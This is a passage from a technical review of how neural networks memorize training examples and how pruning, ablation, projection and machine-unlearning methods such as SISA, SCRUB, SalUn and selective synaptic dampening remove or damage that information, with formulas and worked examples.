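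The losses in factual knowledge fit the averaging argument more closely. The model kept nearly all its accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but lost 78% of its accuracy on company chief executives, one of the rarest kinds tested. The frequency ranking is approximate because it came from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data. Rarely used facts contribute little to an average over ordinary text, but they are also the kind of knowledge worth memorizing under Feldman's long-tail argument.

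### Wrong labels and noise images

Wrong labels allow a clearer test because the right answer is known. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer with 10% random labels and edited the feed-forward steps in its first and last layers. After the edit, the model gave 3.5% of mislabeled training images their wrong labels, down from 82%, and gave 66.5% their true labels, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Measuring sensitivity did help here, because SVD, which doesn't measure it, removed the wrong labels equally well but recovered fewer true ones (59%) and barely improved accuracy on new images.

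The recovered true labels extend Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding of hidden true-class information to a transformer, which could use that information without a new output layer. The separation may depend on training, though, since it grew sharper with stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small.

Bernstein and colleagues used a network small enough that they could compute each layer's Fisher matrix exactly, without the K-FAC approximation. They added 500 images of random noise with random labels to the CIFAR-10 training set. They then trained a ResNet-20 until it classified every training image correctly, which required memorizing the noise images.

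The researchers then projected one layer at a time. In the first layer, about 45 directions (roughly a tenth of the layer's 432 weights in the standard design) were enough for near-maximum accuracy on both training and new CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on the noise images was only about 30%, but chance is 10%, so the network still had some memory of them. In the last layer, accuracy on ordinary and noise images rose together as the researchers kept more directions, and no number of directions separated the two.

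This shows that removing details with the projection affects noise images much more than photographs. As in the stitching experiments, it does not prove that the first layer stores the labels, because later layers may need those details.

To see which images depend on a direction, Bernstein and colleagues used a participation ratio:

$$\Psi^k=\frac{\left(\sum_i c_i^k\right)^2}{n\sum_i (c_i^k)^2}$$

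Here c_i^k is the sensitivity of image i to direction k. The ratio is 1 if all images are equally sensitive and 1/n if only one image is sensitive. In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio fell roughly tenfold from the most to the least sensitive directions. Photographs accounted for most of the sensitivity to the top directions, and noise images for most of the sensitivity to the bottom ones. Even after the tenfold drop, the ratio was far above 1/n, so the bottom directions still affect many images. This is unavoidable because the layer has only 432 weights, too few for each of the 500 noise images to have a separate direction.

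The researchers trained a second network with wrong labels on 10% of the photographs. This time, correctly labeled and mislabeled images contributed in the same proportion to every part of the first layer's ranking. A photograph of a horse labeled "truck" still shows a horse, so the network probably processes it with many of the features it uses for other horses. Projecting the first layer still affected the mislabeled images more than the others and recovered some true labels, but many wrong labels remained.

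### Dependence on clean data

The result also depends on which examples are used to compute the Fisher information. In the third-to-last layer of the network trained on wrong labels, Bernstein and colleagues could partly separate the mislabeled images when they computed it from correctly labeled examples only, and the network then gave many of those images their true labels. The separation weakened when they included the mislabeled images in the average. When they projected all layers together, the network likewise began to ignore the wrong labels with clean data, but the separation largely disappeared with the full training set.

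The likely reason is that mislabeled images make up a tenth of the data, which is enough to affect the average sensitivity. If these images are also unusually sensitive to changes in the weights, the directions they use can rank near the top. Leaving the images out of the average prevents this, but requires knowing which labels are right. Merullo and colleagues had less of this problem because any one memorized passage is a tiny part of ordinary text.

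The all-layer version leaves out interactions between layers, although a change in one layer alters the activations that enter the next. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that these interactions may matter for memorization. They also caution that the layers could differ in quite other ways in larger models, or when the memorized content is more meaningful than noise and random labels.

### Removing the directions of one image

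A projection based on the average does not let researchers choose which memorized examples the network forgets, so Bernstein and colleagues call it de-memorization rather than unlearning. They also tried a more targeted version, in which they computed the Fisher information for a single image and removed the directions to which that image was most sensitive.

The network was more likely to misclassify a chosen noise image than a chosen ordinary photograph. Chosen images with wrong labels returned to their true class more often than they kept the wrong label. But removing nine directions for one noise image also lowered average accuracy on all the noise images from 100% to 76%, while accuracy on the training photographs did not change. The noise images evidently use many of the same directions.

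Mislabeled images were easier to target individually. After nine directions were removed for one of them, the network still gave 99.8% of the mislabeled images their wrong labels. But accuracy on new images fell by about one point, which is a large loss for a single image if thousands have to be forgotten. Methods designed to unlearn chosen examples instead compare the Fisher information of the forget set with that of other data.

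### Memorized tasks in a small transformer

A network can memorize tasks in addition to individual examples. Bernstein and colleagues trained a three-block transformer on sequences of number pairs that follow a linear rule, y = w·x. The model has to infer w from the earlier pairs in the sequence. All training sequences use rules from a fixed set. When this set is small, the model first learns to infer new rules, then loses much of this ability as it memorizes the set.

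Projecting the feed-forward step in the second block onto its most sensitive directions restored some of the lost ability, closing about half of the gap to the best version saved earlier in training, but made the model worse on the memorized rules. Projecting any other part of the network harmed performance on both old and new rules. So the removable memorization in this model was concentrated in one component, whereas Maini and colleagues found memorized wrong labels dispersed across an image classifier. The transformer's activations have only 32 dimensions, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

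### When useful features are lost

Projection can improve accuracy on new data, but it can also remove rare facts. Bernstein and colleagues explain both effects with an exactly solvable linear model. Each example has r informative features, which determine the true label, and d noise features, which distinguish examples from one another but carry no information about the true label. Some of the training labels are wrong.

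A least-squares fit uses all the features. In a limited training set, some barcode features happen to correlate with the errors in the labels, so the model uses them to fit those errors. The barcode of a new example has nothing to do with these errors, and the fitted barcode weights only add noise to the prediction. Deleting them after training lowers the risk, the expected squared error on new examples with correct labels, by

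$$\Delta R=\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-r-d-1}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise. Each of the d barcode features has a variance of 1, so the error it adds to a new prediction is the square of its fitted weight, which averages σ²/(n − r − d − 1). The formula requires n − r to be greater than d + 1.

With 1,000 training examples, 10 informative features and 200 noise features, the factor is 200/789, or about 0.25. If each label is a set of +1 and −1 values and 10% of the values are flipped, the average training value is 0.8 times the true one, and the noise variance is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. Deleting the barcode weights therefore lowers the squared error by about 0.25 × 0.36, or 0.09, per value. An error of about 0.04 remains because the model has learned to predict 0.8 times the true value. With 10,000 examples, the factor falls to 0.02 because chance correlations weaken. With 1,000 examples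 and 600 noise features, it rises to 1.5.

This calculation assumes that the experimenter knows which features are noise. A Fisher projection has to infer this from sensitivity, which in a linear model is the variance of the features along each direction. Noise features all have a true variance of 1, but in a sample of 1,000 examples some combinations of the 200 features appear to have a variance of up to 2.1 by chance. An informative feature stands out from them only if its true variance is above

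$$1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{n-r}}$$

which is about 1.45 here. Below this threshold, the feature mixes with the noise, and removing low-sensitivity directions removes part of it too. If few labels are wrong, it is then best to keep every direction. If many are wrong, the error is lowest when the experimenter keeps an intermediate number.

The rare facts that OLMo-2 lost may be weak features of this kind. They could also be at risk from methods that use low-sensitivity directions for new information. *CrispEdit* (2026) confines edits of a language model to these directions to protect its other abilities, and *CurvDelta* (2026) does the same for fine-tuning and unlearning. *CurvDelta* reports that models kept their other abilities about as well as a retrained reference model. But broad tests can miss damage to knowledge that few questions require, so these methods also need testing on rare facts.

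## Why layers, units and directions give different answers

In image classifiers that have memorized wrong labels, retraining a single layer often leaves the labels in place, while switching off a few units removes them. Projecting away low-sensitivity directions can also remove many of them, with little effect on other predictions. All these results can hold for the same network because each experiment removes part of what the weights contain, and the effect depends on how the experimenter divides the weights into parts.

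### The effect of deleting one part

Let θ be all the weights and θ_B the portion in part B, with zeros everywhere else. If B is a layer or a unit, θ_B contains the weights of that layer or unit. If B is a direction u of length 1, θ_B is (u·θ)u, the portion of the weights that lies along u. Deleting B means subtracting θ_B from θ. A second-order Taylor expansion, which estimates a function from its slope and curvature at one point, gives the change in the loss on example i:

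$$\Delta_i(B)\approx -\,g_i\cdot\theta_B+\tfrac12\,\theta_B^{\top}H_i\,\theta_B$$

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on that example, and the Hessian H_i is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature.

Pruning methods, which set many weights to zero to make a network smaller, have used this expansion since Optimal Brain Damage (1989). Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022), in *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, explain that this early method assumes that the average gradient is zero after training and that the effect of removing one weight does not depend on which others are gone. The first assumption fails for single examples, because their gradients can cancel in the average without being zero. Maini and colleagues saw this with mislabeled and correctly labeled images. The second assumption fails whenever two parts interact. Deleting A and B together changes the loss by

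$$\Delta_i(A\cup B)\approx\Delta_i(A)+\Delta_i(B)+\theta_A^{\top}H_i\,\theta_B$$

Suppose a model's output is a + b, its loss is half the squared error, and the correct output is 2. With a = b = 1, the loss is zero. Deleting either weight raises it to 0.5, but deleting both raises it to 2, twice the sum of the separate effects. If instead a = 1, b = −1 and the correct output is 0, deleting either weight again raises the loss to 0.5, but deleting both leaves it at zero. Yu and colleagues' pruning method searches for weights whose removals cancel out, as in the second case.

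A good choice of directions can make the cross terms vanish. In both cases above, every entry of the Hessian is 1, so the two weights look equally important individually. But the direction that raises both weights has curvature 2, the direction that raises one and lowers the other has curvature 0, and the two directions have no cross term. Moser, Anwar and colleagues (2026) prove in *Layers Matter* that the highest curvature in a layer can exceed the average curvature of its individual weights by a factor as large as the number of weights. Scores for individual weights can therefore miss differences in curvature between directions. However, the cross terms vanish only for the average loss used to find the directions. The same directions can still interact for a memorized example, because its loss has its own curvature.

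The expansion is accurate only for small changes, and deleting a layer is usually a large change. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding why different partitions give different answers than for predicting what a deletion will do.

### A network in which effects simply add

Different ways of dividing a network into parts can give different answers even when the parts don't interact. Imagine a network with two layers of three units, in which each unit adds a fixed amount to an example's margin. The margin is the score for the training label minus the highest other score, so the network gives the training label when the margin is positive. Every unit adds 1 for a typical example, which makes the margin 6. For a mislabeled example, the units in each layer add −1, −1 and +3, so the margin is 2.

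| What the experimenter deletes | Margin, typical example | Margin, mislabeled example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 2 |
| One whole layer | 3 | 1 |
| One unit that adds 3 for the mislabeled example | 5 | −1 |
| One unit that subtracts 1 for the mislabeled example | 5 | 3 |
| All but the most sensitive direction in one layer | 6 | −1.4 |

Deleting a layer leaves the wrong label in place because the layer's units mostly cancel one another. Deleting one of the two strong units flips the prediction because the units that oppose the wrong label remain.

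To explain the last row, suppose each unit's contribution is its activation times an outgoing weight, and the three weights in each layer are 1, 1 and 3. The typical example produces activations of 1, 1 and 1/3, and the mislabeled one produces −1, −1 and 1. If nearly all training examples are typical, the most sensitive direction is proportional to (1, 1, 1/3). Projecting one layer's weights onto this direction changes them to about 1.42, 1.42 and 0.47. The layer still contributes 3 for the typical example, but its contribution for the mislabeled one falls from 1 to about −2.4.

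Deleting only layers would correctly show that no single layer is necessary for the wrong label, while deleting units would correctly show that a single unit is. Neither result shows where the network stores the label. The strong unit in the other layer matters just as much, but a greedy search would stop after finding one of the two.

You and colleagues conclude that a network memorizes minority examples mainly with a few critical units. The example also offers another reading of that result, because it shows that a unit can be critical without specializing in exceptions. All six units in the invented network contribute to both predictions, yet deleting one unit can flip only the prediction for the mislabeled example.

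### Interactions in trained networks

The parts of real networks interact. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, in a small fully connected network, switching off two units together raised accuracy on one class of images by 5.16 percentage points, while switching off each one alone raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) studied interactions in transformers by replacing activations with those from another input. The interaction between a part and the rest of the network is a cross term like the one above, but with changes in activations instead of weights. It disappears when the later layers respond linearly to the changes. The interactions were practically zero in 99 of 129 transformers that a compiler had built from short programs, but large in GPT-2 small, an early language model with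 144 attention heads. When GPT-2 small had to complete a sentence with the right name, replacing the activations of 26 heads known to do this task lowered the margin by about 4.7, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7.

Parts can interact because some act as backups for others. In the same model and task, three heads normally copy the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the margin, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

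A backup head that is idle in the intact network can look irrelevant when heads are deleted one at a time. Gong and colleagues therefore measured how much the effect of deleting each head grew after the first three were removed. This ranked a backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads did similar damage but did not reveal the backups. A memorized label with such a backup would survive the deletion of any single head, but this experiment tested a general language skill, so it does not show how common backups are for memorized examples.

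Layers interact, so the damage from removing several together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, built about 53,000 pruned versions of four language models by removing different combinations of layers, mostly in groups of two. In Qwen3-1.7B, the difference between the actual and summed damage grew from 21% of the actual damage with two groups removed to 50% with six. In Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 7% to 25%.

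Removing two nearby groups usually did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and the extra damage shrank as the groups got farther apart. Each model also had a few critical groups, usually the first ones, any of which more than doubled perplexity when removed alone. Removing two of these did less damage than the sum, because the model had already failed after the first. Su and colleagues found that removing four or more groups worked best when the groups were spread over two or three places. Removing the best single block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher.

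The answer changed when they replaced each removed stretch of layers with a linear map fitted to imitate it. The best choice was then to remove one block, or one block and one other stretch. With eight of its 32 layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B had a best perplexity of 33.6 without the linear maps and 22.2 with them, compared with 13.7 for the full model. So which layers a model can do without depends on what replaces them, as well as on how the experimenter groups them.

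Layers also differ in how sensitive the network is to any change in them. Moser and colleagues measured the highest curvature of the average loss in each layer or block of six image networks, and the largest value in each network was 22 to 195 times the smallest. In ResNet-50, the highest curvature was 3,167 in the first stage and 23.5 in the final layer. Damage from changing an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer holds anything specific to one example.

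### Which examples pruning harms

Pruning often removes the smallest weights wherever they are, so it spreads damage over the whole network. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several pruning levels and removed weights gradually during training. Removing half the weights lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet only from 76.7% to 75.9%, and removing 90% lowered it to 72.6%.

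These averages hid larger changes in particular classes. Hooker and colleagues tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than the overall average. Of the 1,000 classes, 68 differed significantly at 30% pruning, 170 at 50% and 637 at 90%. About 50 would differ by chance, so the result at 30% is weak evidence, but the other two counts are far higher than chance would produce. Some classes did better than average, but the losses were larger and more concentrated than the gains.

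The researchers also found that, at 90% pruning, the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones on about 10% of ImageNet test images. Unpruned networks classified 40% of a sample of these affected images correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar classes, compared with 9% of unaffected images. The label was wrong or impossible to verify for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the unaffected ones.

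Part of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the images. Images near the decision boundary change class most easily and are hard for any network. In the invented network above, any damage that lowered both margins by 3 would change the predicted class of the mislabeled example but not of the typical one. The pruned networks also lost weights during training, so they may never have learned what the unpruned ones did. The experiment shows which examples need the extra weights, but not where a trained network stores information about them.

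More recent work supports the link with rarity, with qualifications. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reports that pruned medical-image classifiers generally lost accuracy on rare diseases earlier and more severely than on common ones. This held across datasets, network designs and pruning methods, though not for every disease. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that two methods of choosing which weights to remove from a vision transformer damaged largely the same classes at 90% pruning, with a rank correlation of 0.81. At 70% pruning, the differences between classes were less reliable, and further training without pruning changed the accuracy of individual classes about as much as pruning did.

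The pruning procedure itself can also cause uneven damage. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studied small networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from tables of data. Most of the uneven damage came from pruning each layer separately, which left the small first layer with too few weights, and a smaller part came from the overall loss of capacity. This does not overturn Hooker and colleagues' results, because large image networks have far more weights in their first layer and standard pruning software leaves that layer intact.

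Pruned language models can also lose the ability to give an answer without losing the information behind it. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half of the weights of Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on questions that the model had to answer in its own words fell by 1.1 points in English but 21.3 points in Swahili. Of the questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and in multiple-choice form, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but no longer produced it for 39% in Swahili and 12% in English.

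In these cases, the first token of the right answer typically still ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. Across nine languages, the share of questions the model answered correctly using its most probable tokens fell from 46.9% to 37.8%. The share for which at least one of ten random samples was correct barely changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Recovery was much rarer in Bengali and Telugu, where pruning may have destroyed more of the information.

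### Removing blocks of layers from language models

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers to find out where language models store knowledge. Each transformer layer adds a correction to a running total, so a block whose output closely resembles its input should matter little. For each block size, they removed the block with the smallest angle between its input and output, then repaired the mismatch this caused with a little more training.

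As the researchers removed layers, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and problem solving, stayed nearly flat and then fell sharply to the level of guessing. This happened after they had removed about 45% to 55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models. A reading test with yes-or-no questions gave similar results. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell as soon as they removed any layers. Letting the model write out its reasoning on MMLU did not make it more sensitive to layer removal, so long answers alone don't explain the losses in math.

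Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are critical for stored knowledge and deep layers matter more for reasoning. Accuracy that stays flat as layers are deleted is weak evidence for the first claim, because deleting layers can lower the margin of many answers before any of them changes. In the invented network, for example, deleting one layer lowers the typical example's margin from 6 to 3. Their model's loss on ordinary text, which also reflects small changes in probability, rose steadily as they removed more layers.

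The choice of layers also mattered much less after repair. Removing the deepest layers except the last worked poorly without further training, but after it, this worked nearly as well as choosing layers more carefully. This fits Su and colleagues' finding that repair changes which layers a model needs.

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, tested how much further training could restore. They removed about a quarter of the layers and trained the models on answers that the original models had written. A pruned Llama-3.1-8B regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks such as mathematics, programming and summarizing. Even training all the remaining weights on GSM8K problems did not close the gap:

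| Model | GSM8K, original | After removal | Best after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

The researchers removed one layer at a time to find out what had broken. The models could usually still summarize text, but removing certain single layers sharply lowered their scores in mathematics or programming. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen often failed to close parentheses in its code. The models also failed at simple sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 when the test scored only the first token of the answer, so the problem was not limited to long chains of reasoning. The most sensitive layers for arithmetic were in the middle of Llama but deeper in Qwen, which casts doubt on the general idea that shallow layers hold knowledge and deep layers handle reasoning.

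Arithmetic performance also fell when Merullo and colleagues removed low-sensitivity directions. Since it fell under both partitions, the results suggest that arithmetic depends on precise calculations that many kinds of damage can disrupt.

### Skills without units of their own

If each skill had its own units, a developer could remove the unwanted skills and keep the rest. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested this with an artificial task. The network receives a string of zeros and ones, in which control digits determine which other digits count. It must decide whether those digits contain an odd or even number of ones. Simple skills cover three digits each, and a composite skill combines three simple skills.

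The researchers trained small networks on two composite skills that used separate digits. To prune the networks while keeping the first skill, they deleted each unit in turn, measured how much the loss on that skill changed, and then removed units starting with those that changed it least. Accuracy on the skill soon fell, but 1,000 more training steps could restore it even after heavier pruning. This was too little training to learn the skill from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived.

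Often, however, part of the second skill could also return with a little training, even when the researchers had removed as many units as they could without losing the first skill. The two skills evidently used some of the same units. How much they overlapped depended on the random starting weights, and in some networks the pruning did remove the second skill. The skills separated more reliably when the researchers trained the network on the first skill with a penalty that pushed whole units toward zero. After that training, they could not recover the second skill at any pruning level.

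Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to keep its ability to predict Python code. Testing every unit was too slow, so they estimated each unit's importance from the first term of the deletion formula, −g·θ_B, averaged over Python files. After moderate further training, the models pruned this way performed about as well on Python as models with random units removed.

Michaud and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has no clear division into Python and non-Python units. Poor importance estimates could also explain the result, because the first term ignores curvature and interactions and correlated only moderately with the actual effects of deletion. The researchers acknowledge that a better pruning strategy might separate skills more cleanly. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so the experiment does not show which other skills the models lost.

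## Removing chosen training examples from a classifier

Training examples share units and weights, as the skills in Michaud and colleagues' networks did, so a developer usually can't remove chosen photographs from a classifier by deleting the part that holds them. The surest method is to train a new network without the photographs, but this is slow. Faster methods either set up the original training so that only part of the model needs retraining, or adjust the finished network until it behaves roughly like one retrained without the photographs.

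In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) sort these methods by what they guarantee. An exact method produces the same model as retraining or, because training is partly random, gives each possible model the same probability. A certified method comes statistically close, and a heuristic method guarantees nothing. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, define "close" by two conditions:

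$$\Pr(U\in B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(R\in B)+\delta,\qquad \Pr(R\in B)\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr(U\in B)+\delta$$

Here U is the model after unlearning, R is a retrained model and B is any set of possible models. Exact removal means ε and δ are both zero. For most methods that adjust a deep network, nobody knows ε and δ, so researchers compare the network's behavior with the behavior of retrained networks.

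### Retraining one part of the model

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The final answer is the models' majority vote. The models exchange no information during training, so an image can influence only one of them. To remove an image, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model.

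If 50,000 training images are split evenly into ten shards, each model trains on 5,000. Removing one image means retraining one model on 4,999 images, which takes about a tenth as long as retraining a single network on the 49,999 that remain.

Slicing saves a little more. Each model first trains on one slice of its shard, then on two, and so on, and the developer saves the weights before adding each slice. Retraining can then restart from the last version saved before the removed image came in. With R slices, the average cost, as a share of retraining the whole shard, is

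$$\frac{2}{3}+\frac{1}{3R}$$

With ten slices per shard, removing an example takes on average 0.7 times as long as retraining the whole shard, so with ten shards, removal is about 14 times as fast as full retraining. Adding more slices can't bring the average below two-thirds of the shard's retraining time, because every removal repeats the last stages of training, which use nearly the whole shard.

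The savings shrink when many requests arrive together. If K requests fall at random on S shards of N images in total, the expected number of images to retrain on is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right)-K$$

In the example, a batch of 10 requests requires retraining on about 32,600 images, and a batch of 30 requires retraining on about 47,900, almost the whole training set. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that SISA stopped saving time at about three requests per shard.

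The SISA experiments used 20 shards with 50 slices each. SISA handled 8 requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 requests on SVHN 2.45 times as fast, with an accuracy loss of less than 2 points. On ImageNet, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and the share of images whose correct class was among the five highest-scoring classes fell by 19.45 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured speed-ups of 4 to 14 times in a simpler setting, a linear classifier on fixed features.

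Bourtoule and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the small number of images per class in each shard. Feldman's long-tail argument suggests that accuracy falls most on atypical examples. At most one of the models has trained on a given rare image, so the others can outvote it on similar new images. Starting every model from a network pretrained on public data greatly reduced the accuracy loss, to about 4 points with ten shards of CIFAR-100. But the guarantee then doesn't cover the pretraining data.

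A developer who can predict which users are much more likely to withdraw their data can put that data in a few small shards, so that removing it leaves the other shards intact. Removing a whole class is harder, because a class spread evenly over the shards affects every model. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) develops variants of SISA for this case.

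Exact removal is much cheaper for a linear classifier on fixed features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use one whose weights depend on the data only through two sums:

$$W=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}B,\qquad G=\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^{\top},\qquad B=\sum_i \phi_i y_i^{\top}$$

Here φ_i is the list of features of image i, y_i encodes its label, and λ is a constant that keeps the weights small. Removing an image means subtracting its terms from both sums and solving for W again, which was 52 to 70 times as fast as retraining. With hand-designed features, the guarantee covered every weight, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 49%. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then did not cover that network's own training data.

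### Adjusting a trained network

SISA has to be in place before training starts. For an ordinary trained network, the simplest approach is to reverse the training on the forget set. Gradient ascent changes the weights θ to raise the loss ℓ on a forgotten example x_f with label y_f:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_f,y_f)$$

Random relabeling instead keeps lowering the loss, but replaces the true label with a random label ỹ, drawn anew at each step:

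$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_f,\tilde y)$$

The step size η is a small positive number.

Neither gradient ascent nor random relabeling has a built-in stopping point. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) shows that in linear regression, every ascent step multiplies the model's error on the removed example by the same factor. If this factor is 1.1 and a retrained model's error would be 1.25 times the original, gradient ascent passes the right value between the second and third steps, and after 20 steps the error is 6.7 times the original. In a simple two-class model, random relabeling gradually pushes the model toward giving both classes equal probability for every input, whatever retraining would have produced.

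Most later methods therefore also use the retain set. The simplest, fine-tuning, trains the network further on the retain set alone, with the expectation that the network will forget the rest. NegGrad+ combines this training with gradient ascent on the forget set.

SCRUB, from *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), keeps the original network as a fixed teacher and trains a copy of it, the student. The student minimizes

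$$\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[a\,d(x;\theta)+b\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]-\frac{1}{|D_f|}\sum_{x\in D_f}d(x;\theta)$$

where D_r is the retain set, D_f is the forget set, and a and b are constants. The distance d(x;θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's output probabilities. The first sum keeps the student close to the teacher and to the true labels on retained examples, and the second pushes it away from the teacher on forgotten ones. Pushing alone also damaged performance on the retain set, which is why the researchers added the first sum. The student can still move too far on the forget set, so SCRUB has an optional step that returns to an earlier version of the student. *Decoupling the Class Label and the Target Concept in Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes this step as a way to reduce the error on the forget set when it has become too high.

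*SalUn* (2023) limits relabeling to some of the weights. It computes a mask m once, from the original weights θ₀, and then trains only the weights whose mask value is 1:

$$m_j=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }|\nabla_j L_f(\theta_0)|\ge\tau\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_j-\eta\,m_j\,\nabla_j\big[\tilde L_f(\theta)+b\,L_r(\theta)\big]$$

L_f is the loss on the forget set with its true labels, L̃_f is the loss on the same images with random wrong labels, L_r is the loss on the retain set, and τ is a threshold. The mask can select a weight that matters for every image, because such a weight can also have a large gradient for the forget set. Maini and colleagues' greedy search avoided this problem.

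Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) makes the missing comparison. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, shrink the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the training set as a whole. They measure importance by the diagonal of the Fisher information, which for each weight is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of the label. If F_j^f is the importance of weight j to the forget set and F_j^D its importance to the full training set, the rule is

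$$\theta_j\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min\!\left(\lambda\,\dfrac{F_j^{D}}{F_j^{f}},\,1\right)\theta_j&\text{if }F_j^{f}>\alpha F_j^{D}\\[2mm]\theta_j&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With α = 10 and λ = 1, a weight of 0.8 whose importance is 0.5 to the forget set and 0.02 to the training set has a ratio of 25. This is above α, so the rule multiplies the weight by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, reducing it to 0.032. A second weight with the same importance to the forget set but 0.1 to the training set has a ratio of 5, so the rule leaves it unchanged. SalUn's mask would treat the two weights alike if their gradients on the forget set were equally large.

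SSD needs no further training, and a developer who has stored the importance values for the training set no longer needs the data itself. Foster and colleagues report that its results in a ResNet18 and a vision transformer are competitive with those of methods that train on retained data. But SSD treats each weight separately, so it can miss private directions that combine several weights, like the one in the two-weight model above.

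The right threshold also depends on the size of the forget set. The training set includes the forget set, so if the forget set is a tenth of the data, F^D is at least a tenth of F^f, and the ratio F^f/F^D can't exceed 10. A threshold of 10 would then select no weights. With five forgotten images out of 50,000, the ratio can reach 10,000, and an average over five images is noisy enough for many weights to cross the threshold by chance.

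### What makes a forget set difficult

Researchers often test these methods on random forget sets, in which most images are easy. Zhao and colleagues instead built forget sets of 3,000 images that differed in how strongly the network had memorized them. They sorted the images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by memorization score and took the 3,000 lowest, the 3,000 closest to 0.5 and the 3,000 highest. They judged each method by how closely it matched the accuracy of a retrained network:

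$$\mathrm{ToW}=(1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t)$$

The three Δ values are the absolute differences in accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and the test set. ToW stands for "tug of war", and a perfect match scores 1. If a method's accuracy differs by 10 points on the forget set, 1 on the retain set and 2 on the test set, it scores 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.87.

Most methods scored lower on more strongly memorized forget sets, largely because of how the memorization score is defined. Even the original network, with no unlearning, scored well on the least memorized images and very poorly on the most memorized ones.

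Random relabeling and SalUn showed the opposite trend. They lower accuracy on the forget set more than other methods do. This is roughly right for strongly memorized images, most of which a retrained network gets wrong, but it is a serious error for the least memorized ones. If a retrained network gets 98% of those right and the relabeled network gets 68%, the first factor alone falls to 0.70. The ranking of methods can therefore reverse from one forget set to another, with the best becoming the worst.

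The second property that Zhao and colleagues studied was entanglement, meaning how thoroughly the forgotten and retained images mix in the activations just before the output layer. Their entanglement score divides the spread within the two groups by the distance between them:

$$\mathrm{ES}=\frac{V_r+V_f}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}$$

V_r is the average squared distance of the retained images from their mean, μ_r. V_f and μ_f are the same quantities for the forgotten images, and μ is the mean of all training images. To vary the score, the researchers sorted images by their distance from μ and took 3,000 from different parts of the list. On CIFAR-10, this gave scores of about 310, 1,077 and 1,612.

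Every method did worse as entanglement increased. The relabeling methods did particularly badly at the highest level, probably because pushing a forgotten image into a wrong class also moves the retained images next to it.

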